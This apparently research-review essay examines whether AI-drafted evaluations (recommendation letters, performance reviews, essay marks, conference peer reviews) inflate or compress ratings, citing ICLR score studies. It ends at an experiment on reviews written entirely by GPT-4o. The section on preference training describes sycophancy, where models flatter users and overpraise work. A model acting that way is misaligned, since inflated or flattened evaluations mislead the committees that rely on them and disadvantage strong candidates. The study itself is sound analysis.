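# Praise inflation when AI drafts evaluations of people

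## What evaluations are for, and what counts as inflation

Schools, employers, universities and scientific journals rely heavily on written evaluations to choose among people. An evaluation is a judgement of a person or their work that someone else will use to make a decision, such as whom to hire, what grade to give or which paper to publish. The reader has seldom watched the candidate at work, or has hundreds of candidates and little time, and relies on the writer to distinguish the good from the adequate. Readers have complained for decades that writers praise too freely for this to work well. The concern now extends to language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which teachers, managers, professors and scientific reviewers use to draft evaluations. If the drafts rate people higher than human evaluators would, or rate them all much the same, readers have less to go on.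 It is hard to establish whether they do without first settling what each kind of document is for and what would count as inflation.

### Four kinds of document

A recommendation letter goes from someone who has taught or supervised a candidate to a stranger who must choose among candidates, usually in an admissions office or on a hiring committee. The candidate asks for the letter and often picks the writer. Hirtle and Kovner (2024), in *Demographic Differences in Letters of Recommendation for Economics Ph.D. Students*, analysed 6,362 letters for 2,227 new economists and found that stronger letters, especially those recommending the candidate to a top department, appear to cause better first jobs and more publications. The writer has little to gain from candour, which helps a committee the writer may never meet and harms a student the writer knows. Professors who defend exaggeration also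 argue that, once it is normal, readers mistake a measured letter for a bad one, so a candid letter may hurt the student more than its content warrants (reported in Penn State's guide for letter writers, *The Paradox of Praise*). Confidentiality helps a little, since writers are franker when students have waived their right, under a 1974 US law, to see their letters.

Employees read the performance reviews their managers write, and so do the people who decide pay, promotion and dismissal. Palshikar, Pawar and colleagues (2017), in *Mining Supervisor Evaluation and Peer Feedback in Performance Appraisals*, describe the usual sequence, in which the employee writes a self-appraisal, the supervisor assesses it, and colleagues add comments. They hand-labelled 2,000 sentences written by supervisors at a large IT company and found 705 strengths, 103 weaknesses and 822 suggestions for improvement.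 Tactful managers often phrase criticisms as suggestions. A manager has to go on working with the person under review, and a harsh review can start an argument or lose a team member a raise, while the cost of a generous one falls mostly on the firm. Managers can also have reasons to rate someone too low. Jawahar and Williams (1998), in *Where all the Children are Above Average*, cite earlier research on managers who marked down rebellious staff despite good work.

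Grades and comments on student work serve two audiences. Students use them to improve, and universities and employers later use the grades to sort applicants. In *Assessments in Education*, a review of the economic research, Sievertsen (2022) explains that generous grades please students, reflect well on the teaching and, in some systems, attract pupils or funding. A teacher who marks too kindly may leave a student believing that they understand more than they do. But kindness can also have an honest purpose, because praise may improve performance. In competitive diving, seven judges score each dive, and the two highest and two lowest scores do not count. Goller and Späth (2023), in *'Good job!' The impact of positive and negative feedback on performance*, treated unusually high discarded scores as praise that arrived more or less at random. Divers who got one did better on their next dive,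 while unusually low scores had no effect on average. A diving score is very different from written comments on an essay, but the study gives some support to teachers who believe that praise works. Encouragement becomes a problem when a third party uses it as a measurement. To deal with this, the neurology teachers in *Perspectives and Experiences of Clinical Neurology Faculty Regarding the End-of-Rotation Assessment* might criticise a student aloud but were less inclined to put the criticism in the written assessment.

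In peer review, researchers assess a manuscript for a journal editor or conference committee, which then decides whether to publish it. The authors also see the comments. A review judges a piece of work, but publications go on to decide careers. Reviewers are usually unpaid and anonymous to the authors, so they risk less by being candid than a teacher or manager does. But criticism takes effort, because a reviewer who finds fault has to read closely enough to defend the finding. Anonymity gives less protection when a university asks outside scholars to assess a colleague for promotion. Weyland (2019), in *Promotion Letters*, argues that scholars' reluctance to write critical assessments skews who agrees to write. A file can then mislead even when all the praise in it is sincere, because the scholars who had doubts declined to write.

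### From polishing a sentence to making the judgement

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from a very large body of text, to continue a piece of writing plausibly. Given a request and some material, it can produce a letter or a report in seconds. People use it for evaluations in different ways. A professor may write a letter and ask only for grammar corrections. A manager may type six rough notes and ask for four paragraphs. A teacher may supply an essay and the marking criteria and ask for comments, but decide the grade themselves. A reviewer may upload a manuscript, ask for a complete review with a score, and submit the result unchanged. An evaluation is *AI-assisted* if a person used a language model for part of the text and remained answerable for the judgement. Someone who signs a draft after a glance is as answerable for it as someone who rewrote every line. An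 evaluation is *fully generated* if the model wrote all of it, including any score. The distinction affects where inflation could enter. If a reviewer chooses a score of six and has the model write only the comments, the comments may become warmer while the score stays the same.

### Inflation, compression and wording

A simple equation keeps the possibilities apart:

rating = a + b × quality + noise

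Quality is whatever the evaluation is supposed to measure. A change in *a* raises or lowers everyone's rating by the same amount. *b* is how much the rating rises when quality rises by one point, and noise is everything else that affects the rating, such as the evaluator's mood or a candidate's bad day. *Inflation* is a rise in ratings or praise that no rise in quality explains, which in the equation is an increase in *a*. *Compression* is a narrowing of the gap between the ratings of strong and weak candidates or work, which is a decrease in *b*.

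Suppose a careful evaluator rates three candidates 3, 5 and 8 out of ten. A second evaluator adds two points to each and writes 5, 7 and 10. The order and the gaps stay the same, and a reader who knows about the two points can subtract them. A third evaluator writes 6, 6.5 and 7, which raises the weakest candidate by three points and lowers the strongest by one. The order is still the same, but the gap between those two has shrunk from five points to one, so random errors of half a point in each rating could make them tie. Stretching the scale back out does not help much, because it enlarges the errors by the same factor.

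The third set of ratings also contains some inflation, because the average rose from 5.3 to 6.5. (In the equation, *b* is about 0.2 and *a* about 5.4, but much of that high *a* comes from the flat slope, so the average is the safer measure of inflation.) Another reason inflation and compression often occur together is that scales have a maximum. Adding two more points to 5, 7 and 10 gives 7, 9 and 10, because the top rating cannot rise. As Sievertsen notes, prices can rise forever, but grades can rise only until everyone has the best one.

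Neither effect requires a dishonest evaluator. Golman and Bhatia (2012), in *Performance Evaluation Inflation and Compression*, model a manager who wants to rate accurately, sees performance only through an imperfect signal, and feels worse about rating someone too low than too high. The best rating for such a manager is

rating = m + k × (signal − m) + c

where *m* is the average competence of the staff. The fraction *k* is the share of the variation in signals that comes from real differences in competence, and it does the work of *b*. The constant *c* is a margin of safety against underrating. In their worked example average competence is 50, with a standard deviation of 8, and the error in the signal has a standard deviation of 6. That makes *k* equal to 64/(64 + 36), or 0.64. One employee looks like a 60 and another like a 40. Allowing for luck, the manager's best estimates are 56.4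 and 43.6. She minds underrating six times as much as overrating, so she adds 5.1 to both, which leaves one chance in seven that a rating is too low, and writes down about 61.5 and 48.7. A gap of 20 has become a gap of about 13, and both employees have done better than the evidence warranted.

In this model, ratings are compressed because managers lack information. A manager with a poor measure of performance is statistically right to pull estimates toward the middle, whereas a perfect measure would let them rate everyone correctly. Bunched ratings may therefore mean that the evaluator was timid, or only that they knew little. The same ambiguity arises when comparing AI-assisted evaluations with human ones, since an AI working from a short CV has very little information for telling people apart.

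Praise can also inflate in words alone. If writers call one candidate in ten "outstanding" one year and one in three a few years later, while scores and candidates stay the same, only the word has lost value. In American medicine, words of praise have lost much of their value. Jn Pierre, Weber and Abramowicz (2021), in *Attitudes towards and impact of letters of recommendation for anesthesiology residency applicants*, surveyed directors of specialist training programmes. Of the 34 who listed words that mark a weak letter, fourteen named "good" and seven named "strong", though a couple of other respondents counted "strong" as praise. Medical schools also send a summary of each student's record, the Medical Student Performance Evaluation, and 85% of programme directors in a 2024 survey used it to choose whom to interview, according to Jabri, Taftafa and colleagues (2026), in *The Medical Student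 Performance Evaluation in global medical education*. Many of these summaries end in a single ranking adjective. *Does the Medical Student Performance Evaluation Change the Decision* describes these adjectives as largely positive even for the lowest-performing students, with no consistency between schools in which students each one covers.

Readers still rely on these adjectives. In *Impact of the final adjective in the Medical Student Performance Evaluation*, Ward, Palazzi and colleagues (2018) gave 56 experienced faculty members pairs of invented summaries. When the summaries had no adjective, 82% preferred the student described as stronger. When that student was labelled "excellent" and the weaker one "outstanding", only 43% did. The summaries explained that "outstanding" meant the top fifth of the class and "excellent" the next fifth, so the readers were responding to the rank as much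 as to the word. In a setting like this, a drafting tool that replaces an adjective with a warmer one could still change who gets an interview.

### Telling a high rating from an inflated one

Suppose a human reviewer gives a paper 4 and an AI-assisted reviewer gives it 6. The difference could equally come from inflation in the second review or harshness in the first, and the scores alone are not enough to tell which. A rise in scores over time is also hard to interpret, because only part of it may be inflation. Sievertsen reports an analysis of rising grades at Clemson University, in South Carolina, between 1982 and 2001. About a quarter of the increase came from students moving into leniently marked subjects and another quarter from better students. Almost half had no explanation except softer marking.

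Each case lacks a standard outside the rating itself. One possible standard is the opinion of other people who have judged the same work. Comparing their ratings also makes it possible to measure *leniency*, an evaluator's tendency to rate higher than other evaluators rate the same person or work. (Management researchers often use the word for any upward bias in ratings.) The clinical examination for membership of the UK's Royal Colleges of Physicians is nearly ideal for measuring leniency, because two examiners watch each encounter between candidate and patient and mark it without conferring. McManus, Thompson and Mollon (2006), in *Assessment of examiner leniency and stringency ('hawk-dove effect')*, used 142,030 of these marks to place 1,259 examiners on one scale of severity. Differences between candidates accounted for about 87% of the variance they analysed, and differences in examiners'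 leniency for 12%. Correcting for the examiners would have passed 2.6% of candidates who had failed and failed 1.5% who had passed. Leniency can have a much larger effect. *Inter-rater reliability in clinical assessments* cites a 2008 study of a communication-skills test in which leniency accounted for 44% of the variation in scores, and students' ability for about 10%.

However, comparing judges with one another shows only who is more lenient than whom, so it cannot detect leniency that all of them share equally. Detecting that requires a result that doesn't depend on the judges, such as an exam or a record of later performance. British teachers predict their pupils' exam grades for university applications, and in research that Sievertsen reviews, 75% of the predictions were higher than the grade the pupil got. But some teachers may have been optimistic on purpose, to encourage the pupil.

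Later performance has problems as a standard for judging evaluations. Researchers can observe it only in the people who got the place. If strong letters cause better first jobs and more publications, as Hirtle and Kovner conclude, then an undeserved letter can help produce the success that later seems to justify it. Researchers have also seldom collected the data. Emergency medicine has used a standardised letter for thirty years, but Hegarty, Hegarty and colleagues (2025), in *A 30-year History of the Emergency Medicine Standardized Letter of Evaluation*, found only limited work connecting the ratings to how the young doctors later performed. National data presented in 2025 do show a clear association.

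### Lenient raters before AI

One way to detect inflation without knowing anyone's true quality is to change what the ratings are for and see whether they change. Jawahar and Williams pooled 22 studies that did this, with a total sample of 57,775. Ratings that would affect pay or promotion were about a third of a standard deviation higher than ratings for research or staff development. The gap was 0.41 standard deviations in real workplaces and 0.09 in laboratories, and it was larger when the raters were practising managers than when they were students. The results varied widely across studies, and some of these subgroups were small. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if raters know the accurate rating and depart from it when it would hurt someone.

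Psychologists have studied people's reluctance to give bad news since 1970, when Rosen and Tesser named it the MUM effect, for "keeping Mum about Undesirable Messages". Dibble (2017), in *It's More Than Self-Presentation*, asked students to imagine that they had glimpsed a close friend's exam mark and that the friend wanted to know it. On a seven-point scale, reluctance to tell averaged 5.44 when the friend had failed and 2.27 when the friend had passed. It made no difference whether the friend asked in person, by text or by email. Fear of distressing the friend predicted reluctance far better than fear of being blamed did. The students were answering a questionnaire about an imagined situation, so the exact numbers deserve little weight. But if the discomfort is mostly about the other person's feelings, writing at a distance will not remove it.

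Professional training does not remove it either. Penn State's *The Role of Criticism* cites a survey about evaluating students who might go on to treat patients. Almost all the respondents were doctoral-level psychologists, and 12.4% said they would leave out a student's alcohol or drug problem if they knew about it.

The historian Peter Stearns dates the inflation of American reference letters to the 1960s in *Some Historical Perspectives on Reference Inflation*, an article for the American Association of University Professors. Letters from the 1930s could be blunt. In one, the writer says a teacher's pupils "are fairly well interested in their work, but never excel". In 1966, the psychologist George Siskind examined references for medical interns and found that 87% were resoundingly positive and only 6% contained any specific criticism. Stearns attributes the change to fiercer competition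 for college places and to teachers who had come to see themselves as their students' supporters. He finds no evidence that fear of lawsuits started it. A language model that wrote exactly as generously as these referees would produce inflated letters without making the inflation worse.

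## Four views of what AI drafting does to evaluations

People who write about AI drafting disagree about whether models are more generous than human referees already were, and whether it would matter. Most hold one of four views. Some think that training on human approval makes the drafts too kind. Others think kindness is a minor problem and compression does the real damage. A more resigned group thinks that many of these documents were rituals before AI arrived, and that AI only makes the ritual easier to perform. The optimists expect AI help to make evaluations more detailed, more even and less dependent on how well the evaluator writes.

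### Training on approval makes drafts kinder

After a language model has learned to continue text, its developers usually train it further on people's opinions of its answers. People compare pairs of answers and pick the better one, a second program learns to predict their choices, and the developers adjust the model until its answers score well with that program. This is *preference training*: training a model to produce the answers that people, or a model imitating their judgements, rate higher. Many researchers blame it for *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to say what its user seems to want to hear, at the cost of accuracy. The argument that it also produces kind evaluations goes like this:

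1. People comparing answers tend to prefer warm and persuasive text, even where something cooler would be more accurate.
2. The program that predicts their choices therefore gives warm text a higher score, or reward.
3. Training the model to earn more reward makes warm text more common than it was.
4. A few notes about a student or an employee leave open how warm the evaluation should be, so the warmth acquired in training fills the gap.

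Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, supply the mathematics for the middle of this argument. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, is a common form of preference training.) In their idealised model, training changes the probability of each possible answer according to its reward:

new probability = old probability × e^(β × reward) ÷ Z

Here β measures how hard the developers push for reward, and Z rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. Before training, a model might turn a manager's notes on a middling employee into a glowing draft 30% of the time and a measured one 70% of the time. If glowing drafts earn one point more reward, training raises their share to 54% when β is 1 and to 76% when β is 2. A model that never wrote glowing drafts would not start, because this kind of training only amplifies tendencies the model already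 has.

Shapira and colleagues mainly study models that agree with a user's false belief. They mention praise beyond a work's merits only in a footnote, as something other researchers count as sycophancy. But their theorem covers any measurable tendency in a model's answers, so it also applies to overpraise if overpraise earns more reward.

Whether preference training inflates praise in evaluations is an empirical question. In *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language*, Abdulhai, White and colleagues (2026) suggest that training on many people's approval, without a way to follow any individual's preferences, may favour text that most people find convincing. They compare the result to clickbait. They are discussing emotional and persuasive prose in general, and do not directly attribute high scores to preference training. Extending their suggestion to letters and reviews also requires assuming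 that the persuasive way to write about a person is to praise them.

The argument is somewhat stronger because the letter writer sees the draft first and decides whether it is good enough to send. Letter writers seldom object to a flattering draft, and the committee it might mislead has no say in the decision.

However, a sycophantic model tries to please its user, who in this case is the evaluator, not the candidate. If a reviewer thinks a paper is poor and tells the model so, a sycophantic model should agree and write a harsh review. Sycophancy toward the user therefore produces kind evaluations only when evaluators want them, as people writing recommendation letters generally do. To explain kind peer reviews, holders of this view need the broader claim that preference training favours warmth toward whoever the text is about.

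### The harm is compression

In *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026), Sharma, Joachims and Dean of Cornell University study peer review at machine-learning conferences. They find the compression of ratings "particularly concerning" because compressed reviews give the people deciding on a paper less information and add noise to the decision. William Kay, who teaches statistics at Cardiff University, makes a similar complaint about marking. For *Can GenAI be trained to mimic human markers of extended written assignments* (2026), Kay, Rutherford and colleagues had ChatGPT mark undergraduate essays. In Cardiff University's *GenAI cannot accurately mark essays in Higher Education* (2026), Kay describes a "systematic compression of marks towards the middle". A University of Cambridge report on AI marking describes a "central tendency bias".

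They argue that a committee choosing among candidates relies on the differences between the candidates' evaluations and gets little help from the average. If a model gives similar ratings to strong and weak work, evaluations that rely on its ratings are less useful to the committee, whether the ratings are generous, fair or harsh on average. Suppose that three essays deserve 52, 62 and 72 out of a hundred and receive 60, 62 and 64. The average is 62 in both cases, so a department that checks its averages for inflation will find none. But the gap between the best and worst essays has shrunk from 20 marks to four, and the best student has lost eight marks.

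The main reason to separate this view from the worry about kindness is that compression harms the strongest candidates as well as readers. Drafts that are merely too kind harm readers but benefit the people evaluated.

The reason an AI model compresses may depend on the task. When it drafts a letter from six notes, it may lack information, like the managers in Golman and Bhatia's model. When it marks an essay, it has the whole text, so compression would have to come from weak judgement or a preference for safe marks. The cause affects how long the problem will last. Kay allows that more sophisticated models may come closer to human judgement, which could fix the marking of essays. But a better model still won't have the facts about a student that the professor left out.

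### AI only makes a ritual cheaper

Ian Bogost made this case in *The End of Recommendation Letters*, published in The Atlantic in April 2023, a few months after ChatGPT appeared. Professors write many recommendation letters, which "all tend to be more or less the same" but still take a lot of time. Bogost writes that ChatGPT cannot explain why anyone should recommend a particular student for a particular role, but it is good at producing plausible versions of work that the writer does not care much about. A Texas professor who used it for letters found the results quite generic, then wondered what that implied about the average letter. Bogost considers much of a professor's day to be office work of this sort, and he thinks AI can do some of it.

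The argument's premises are that the documents gave readers little information to begin with and that the AI versions resemble the ones they replace. If both are true, institutions lose almost nothing and the writers save time.

*On the Use of Letters of Recommendation in Astronomy and Astrophysics* (Barron, Bezanson and colleagues, 2024) gives the fullest support for the first premise. It is an open letter from eleven astronomers to the American Astronomical Society's task force on graduate admissions. Doctoral programmes in their field receive hundreds of applications for fewer than 20 offers, and many students apply to between 10 and 20 programmes. Each application requires three letters, so a handful of professors may face a thousand letters, which they can only skim on a first reading. Most applicants have one research supervisor who knows their work, so the other two letters often come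 from people with little to report, such as the instructor of a single class. Committees commonly ignore these letters, but they can give too much weight to a letter from a prominent scientist they know.

The astronomers also complain of vague platitudes in the letters and of "letter inflation", in which every student is described as exceptional. They repeat an old finding from psychology that two letters by one writer about different applicants agree more than two letters by different writers about the same applicant. If that holds generally, a letter reflects its author's habits at least as much as it reflects the candidate. They would rather see a portfolio of the student's own work, with a short note from a supervisor confirming who did what.

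The astronomers report hearing of many AI letters and list them among the reasons to distrust the system. But someone who accepts their description of human letters has less reason to regret the loss of those letters. SAEM's *Example*, a guide from the American society for academic emergency medicine, asks whether using AI is much different from working from a template, as many letter writers do. In *AI-Generated Letters of Recommendation*, the schoolteacher Honner doubts that anyone reads the 60,000 letters that accompany 30,000 applications to MIT, and suspects that software scores them. He then found that Naviance, a website that schools use for college applications, had added a button for composing letters with AI.

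One detail in Bogost's essay counts against his conclusion. Matt Huculak, of the University of Victoria libraries, told him that most professors keep a store of old letters sorted into categories such as excellent, good and average. A professor who reaches for the average folder is recycling text, but has also ranked the student, and an experienced reader may be able to recover the ranking. If an AI tool drafts every letter as though from the excellent folder, that information goes. (Huculak himself asked ChatGPT for an excellent letter and then wrote the opposite of what it produced. The student won a scholarship at Cambridge.)

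Another objection is that a letter can be informative even if readers learn nothing from its sentences. Doctorow (2023), in *Plausible Sentence Generators*, points out that reference letters are a fair bit of work, so a professor's willingness to write one shows respect for the student. Mollick (2024), in *AI’s ability to write for us*, describes letter writers as "setting our time on fire" to show that they support the candidate. If the effort conveys the support, AI drafting removes that signal by reducing the work. An article in Knowledge at Wharton, a business school's magazine, is more hopeful. According to the article, AI has ended the cover letter's usefulness as a sign of a good match between applicant and job, but the recommendation letter is a signal that AI cannot create.

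### AI help makes evaluations better

Advocates of AI drafting point out that what a committee reads about a candidate depends partly on how well the evaluator writes and how much time they had, which is unfair to candidates. *AI will now draft your residency recommendation letter*, an article from the Association of American Medical Colleges (AAMC), collects accounts from doctors who recommend students for residency, the hospital training that follows medical school in the United States. Lisa Daniels Torrisi, who teaches critical care medicine at Emory University, used to write letters the way she dictated notes in intensive care, in bullet points with terrible grammar, and then hand them to her husband to polish. Now an AI tool turns her notes into paragraphs, which she edits. Ronald Rodriguez, a urology professor in Texas, used to change the name on an old letter and add some observations.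 He now gives the tool his recollections of the student in no particular order, and thinks the letters have become much more personal. Juliana Coraor Fried, a resident at Pennsylvania Hospital, argues that evaluators can use the time they save for the parts of a letter that only someone who knows the applicant could write.

On this view, AI reduces the noise in the equation for ratings. The evaluator supplies the observations and judgement, and the model supplies organisation and prose, so differences between letters depend less on the writer and more on the candidate. Snedegar, Pilkerton and colleagues (2025), in *Implementation of Artificial Intelligence in Writing Letters of Recommendation*, see a gain in fairness for students whose schools or backgrounds give them little access to strong advocates. They also concede that AI may make weaker candidates look better than they are, making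 letters less useful for telling applicants apart.

Another argument for AI drafting is that it could reduce biased wording. Leung, Sagar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI Mitigate Bias in Writing Letters of Recommendation?*, review evidence that letters for women contain more hedges, faint praise and remarks that raise doubt. They hope that a model could help writers avoid such language, and could help people who need support to write professionally in the language of the letter. Whoever signs the letter remains solely accountable for it. One of their examples of a remark that raises doubt is "while not the best student I have had". The phrase may well be unfair if writers use it more readily about women, but it also compares the student with others, which is what a committee wants. If a model deletes the phrase, the letter loses information along with the bias, unless the writer replaces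 it with a fairer comparison.

AI drafting also has advocates in human resources, though the three whom SHRM, an association of HR professionals, interviewed in 2023 all worked for companies that sell performance-management software. Cara Brennan Allamano, of Lattice, said that AI helps managers give deeper and clearer feedback. Kenneth Matos, of Culture Amp, said that AI can make evaluations more rounded by gathering comments from colleagues and customers. He also expected it to help managers who don't write reviews often enough to get good at it. Such a manager might write that someone has an "attitude problem", and the model could suggest more constructive wording. That would help the employee, who learns little from the original phrase. It would help a director deciding on a promotion only if the new wording still described the problem.

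### Where the views are compatible

Drafts can be both too kind and too close together in their ratings, as when a model raises the ratings of weak work and leaves those of strong work alone. Morgan (2025), in *Digital Signature*, fears that AI is changing recommendation letters in ways that "fundamentally challenge our ability to assess candidates" for orthopaedic surgery, and either effect alone would justify that fear.

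The claim that these documents are rituals is mostly about how much they matter, so it is compatible with almost any view of the drafts themselves. It is more plausible for some documents than for others. A third letter from a class instructor may change nothing, but conference committees rely on reviewers' scores to decide which papers to accept, so inflated scores could change careers.

Optimism and worry about AI help can also both be justified. AI may improve the comments of a reviewer who picks the score alone, and inflate the score of another who lets the model pick it. The views on variation are harder to reconcile. Advocates of AI drafting want less variation between evaluators, while critics of compression object that there is too little variation between candidates. Both can be right, but a set of very similar letters doesn't show which kind of variation has been reduced.

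Mollick is conflicted about AI drafting. He expects it to turn some useful documents into "mere ceremony". But he also expects AI to write better letters than most he receives, so a professor who writes poorly may harm a student by refusing to use it. He still writes his own letters and wonders whether his students will suffer for it.

### Four questions that divide them

*Do AI-drafted evaluations rate higher, and for whom?* The average rating will not settle which view is right, because three of the four are compatible with some rise in it. The ratings of strong candidates are more informative. Approval training should raise these too, at least until they reach the top of the scale, whereas compression should leave them unchanged or lower them. Compression is harder to separate from real help. Compression would raise the ratings of weak candidates, and real help would raise those of candidates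 whose evaluators write badly, but these may often be the same people. Separating the two effects requires some measure of the candidate that does not come from the letter.

*Does the leniency come from the model or from its user?* Sharma and colleagues raise this question about reviewers, since a person chooses the final rating on an AI-assisted review and may have accepted, changed or ignored the model's suggestion. Lenient evaluators may also be more likely to use AI, in which case their evaluations would be kinder than other people's even if the model added nothing. Researchers can isolate the model's contribution by giving it the same material with different requests, but this can't show what real evaluators ask for.

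*Do people correct it?* Sharma and colleagues suggest that reviewers might do so by lowering the score the model proposes, asking it to be more critical, or using it only to expand criticisms they have already written. Mollick is doubtful about correction in general. He argues that people anchor on the first draft they see, so its influence survives even a complete rewrite. The optimists' case relies heavily on evaluators checking the draft against their own knowledge of the person.

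Inflated praise is hard to correct for, even when AI inflates it uniformly, if only some evaluators use AI and they do not disclose it. Readers do not know which letters to discount, so a candidate with a frank human referee loses out. Compression is worse, because readers cannot recover differences between candidates that the evaluations leave out.

Few of the people quoted above have answered all four questions, so some of the predictions below are inferences from their premises rather than predictions they made.

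| View | Higher ratings, and for whom? | Model or user? | Do people correct it? | Can readers adjust? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval training | Yes, for nearly everyone | Mainly the model | Seldom, because writers like warm drafts | Partly, if they know who used AI |
| Compression | Weak candidates gain; strong ones stand still or lose | Mainly the model | Partly, if evaluators form their own judgement | No, because the differences are gone |
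| Ritual | About as high as human evaluations already were | The user and the custom | Seldom, because little depends on it | They already do, by skimming and discounting |
| Better evaluations | Mainly candidates whose evaluators write badly or lack time | The user, through thin notes or careless requests | Yes, because the signer edits and answers for the text | They have little to adjust for |

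## Peer reviews that researchers submitted with AI help

Much of the evidence on how AI help changes real evaluations comes from the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine learning conference. Three or more reviewers usually read each paper, and ICLR posts their reviews and scores online, even for rejected papers, so anyone can compare them. In 2024, reviewers scored papers 1, 3, 5, 6, 8 or 10, where 5 meant marginally below the bar for acceptance and 6 marginally above it. They also rated their own confidence from 1 to 5. An area chair then read the reviews and wrote a meta-review recommending acceptance or rejection. Researchers who study AI use at ICLR have to infer it from the text of the reviews.

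### Detecting AI help

In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) were the first to measure how AI help affects review scores. They ran all 28,028 reviews from ICLR 2024 through GPTZero, a commercial detector that estimates the probability that a human wrote the whole text, and counted a review as AI-assisted if that estimate was below 50%. To measure false positives, they also tested reviews from 2018 to 2023, written before ChatGPT came out, and GPTZero flagged 1.7% of them. After correcting for this error rate, they estimated that at least 15.8% of the 2024 reviews had AI help. The true share is probably higher, because they didn't correct for AI text that GPTZero missed. The journal version (Russo, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) adds open-source detectors and reports the same figure.

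Liang, Izzo and colleagues (2024), in *Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale*, estimated the share of AI text in a whole collection of reviews without judging any single review. They counted how often each adjective appears in human reviews and in reviews that they had a language model write. A new collection should be a mixture of the two:

frequency in new reviews = (1 − α) × frequency in human text + α × frequency in AI text

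Here α is the share of AI text. Suppose "commendable" appears in one human sentence per thousand and in ten AI sentences per thousand. If it appears in two sentences per thousand in the new reviews, α is about 11%. The real method fits α to all the adjectives at once. For ICLR 2024, the estimate was 10.6% of sentences, up from 1.6% a year earlier. The highest share, 16.9%, was at EMNLP, a conference on language processing, whose reviewers probably knew the tools best. Reviews for 15 journals in the Nature group showed no significant rise.

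Liang and colleagues tested the method on mixtures of human and AI text in known proportions, and its error on ICLR reviews was below two percentage points. Using ChatGPT to correct the grammar of human reviews barely changed the estimate. But when a model expanded a reviewer's outline into a full review, the method counted the result as AI text. A high α therefore shows that a model did much of the writing, but the opinions may still have been the reviewer's own.

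Detection errors also affect comparisons of scores. Random errors mix the two groups and make a real gap look smaller. If one in ten of the reviews labelled AI-assisted had no AI help, and one in ten of the others did, a gap of 0.30 points would appear as 0.24. Errors that depend on tone are more serious because they could create a false gap. For example, the praise word "commendable" became almost ten times as common in ICLR reviews in 2024. A detector that relies on such words may flag some human-written reviews because they are kind. Researchers could check for this by testing whether older reviews that a detector wrongly flags have higher scores than other reviews from the same period.

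### Slightly higher scores, mostly for weak papers

Russo Latona and colleagues compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper so that differences in paper quality would not distort the results. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores that were 0.14 points higher on average. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher in 53.4% of pairs, compared with the 50% expected if AI assistance had no effect. The gap was 0.45 points for papers that another human reviewer had given the lowest possible score.

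Although small, the 0.14-point gap may have changed some acceptance decisions. Russo Latona and colleagues paired each paper that had exactly one AI-assisted review with a paper that had none but had the same number of reviews and identical scores apart from one. For example, a paper with human scores of 5 and 6 and an AI-assisted score of 8 might be paired with one whose human reviewers gave 5, 6 and 7. The papers with an AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, whose other scores averaged between 5 and 6, the difference was 4.9 percentage points.

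The 13.8% overall rise in the odds of acceptance that Russo Latona and colleagues measured is about what the score gap would produce. Raising one of three or four scores by 0.14 lifts the paper's average by about 0.04. In a later analysis of ICLR by Sharma and colleagues, a full extra point on the average multiplied the odds of acceptance by about 28, so 0.04 of a point would raise them by about 14%. For borderline papers, Russo Latona and colleagues estimate a 31% rise in the odds, more than twice what the score gap would produce, but this estimate is uncertain enough to be consistent with 14%.

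Sharma and colleagues pooled 74,414 reviews from the 2024 and 2025 conferences. They applied Liang and colleagues' word-frequency method to each review and labelled the 22.5% with α above 15% as AI-assisted. These labels are less reliable than Liang and colleagues' estimates for whole conferences, because a single review has far fewer words.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether AI-assisted reviewers favour papers written with AI help, and found no clear evidence that they do. Among the 10,945 papers that had both AI-assisted and other reviews, the AI-assisted reviews scored human-written papers 0.24 points higher and AI-assisted papers 0.34 points higher, and chance could plausibly explain the difference between the two gaps. Across all papers, the gaps were 0.25 and 0.63 points, and adjusting for subject area barely changed them, but those averages compare reviews of different papers.

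To see which papers benefited, they set aside one randomly chosen human review of each paper as a measure of its quality and compared the remaining reviews. For papers that the set-aside reviewer had scored 3 or lower, AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.4 to 0.5 points higher than human reviews did. The gap shrank as quality rose, to almost zero for strong papers. AI-assisted papers made up 6.2% of the weakest group and 2.2% of the strongest. Most of the apparent favouritism therefore arises because AI-assisted reviews give weak papers higher scores and AI-assisted papers are more often weak. But one reviewer's score is a rough measure of quality, and some papers in the bottom group must have been better than that score suggested. The gap for truly weak papers may therefore be larger than 0.5.

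Other comparisons of strong papers mostly agree. Among the human-written papers that ICLR accepted, scores were 0.05 points lower in AI-assisted reviews than in other reviews. At NeurIPS, another large machine-learning conference, nearly all public reviews are of accepted papers, and AI help made no significant difference to the scores of human-written papers in 2024 or 2025. The exception is the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), where public reviews are also mostly of accepted papers. In 2025, AI-assisted reviews there scored human-written papers 0.08 points higher on a five-point scale, a small difference but one unlikely to be due to chance.

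The AI-assisted scores at ICLR are both inflated and compressed, since the average rose and the gap between weak and strong papers narrowed. Strong papers had room to rise, since human reviewers gave accepted papers only about 6.5 out of 10 on average, but they didn't. This fits poorly with the view that training on approval makes evaluations kinder to nearly everyone. A reviewer's lack of knowledge about the paper doesn't quite explain the pattern either. Like the manager in Golman and Bhatia's model, a reviewer who only lacked knowledge would pull every score toward the middle. Strong papers would lose about as much as weak ones gained, and the average would stay the same. A poorly informed reviewer who was also afraid of underrating a paper would produce roughly the observed pattern, with or without AI.

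AI-assisted reviews also agreed with the conference's final decisions less often than human reviews did, 73.8% of the time compared with 77.7%. Sharma and colleagues counted a score above 5 as a vote to accept. Among papers that the set-aside reviewer had scored 5, more than nine in ten of the AI-assisted reviews that disagreed with the decision had favoured a paper that ICLR rejected. Area chairs read these scores before deciding, so the comparison is better evidence of which reviews they followed than of which reviewers were right.

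### When the model chooses the score

To see what scores a model would give on its own, Sharma and colleagues had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model released in 2024, write complete reviews of 540 papers from ICLR 2025. They gave it the conference's guidelines and did not ask it to be lenient or harsh. They avoided the newer GPT-5 because its training data might have included the real reviews.

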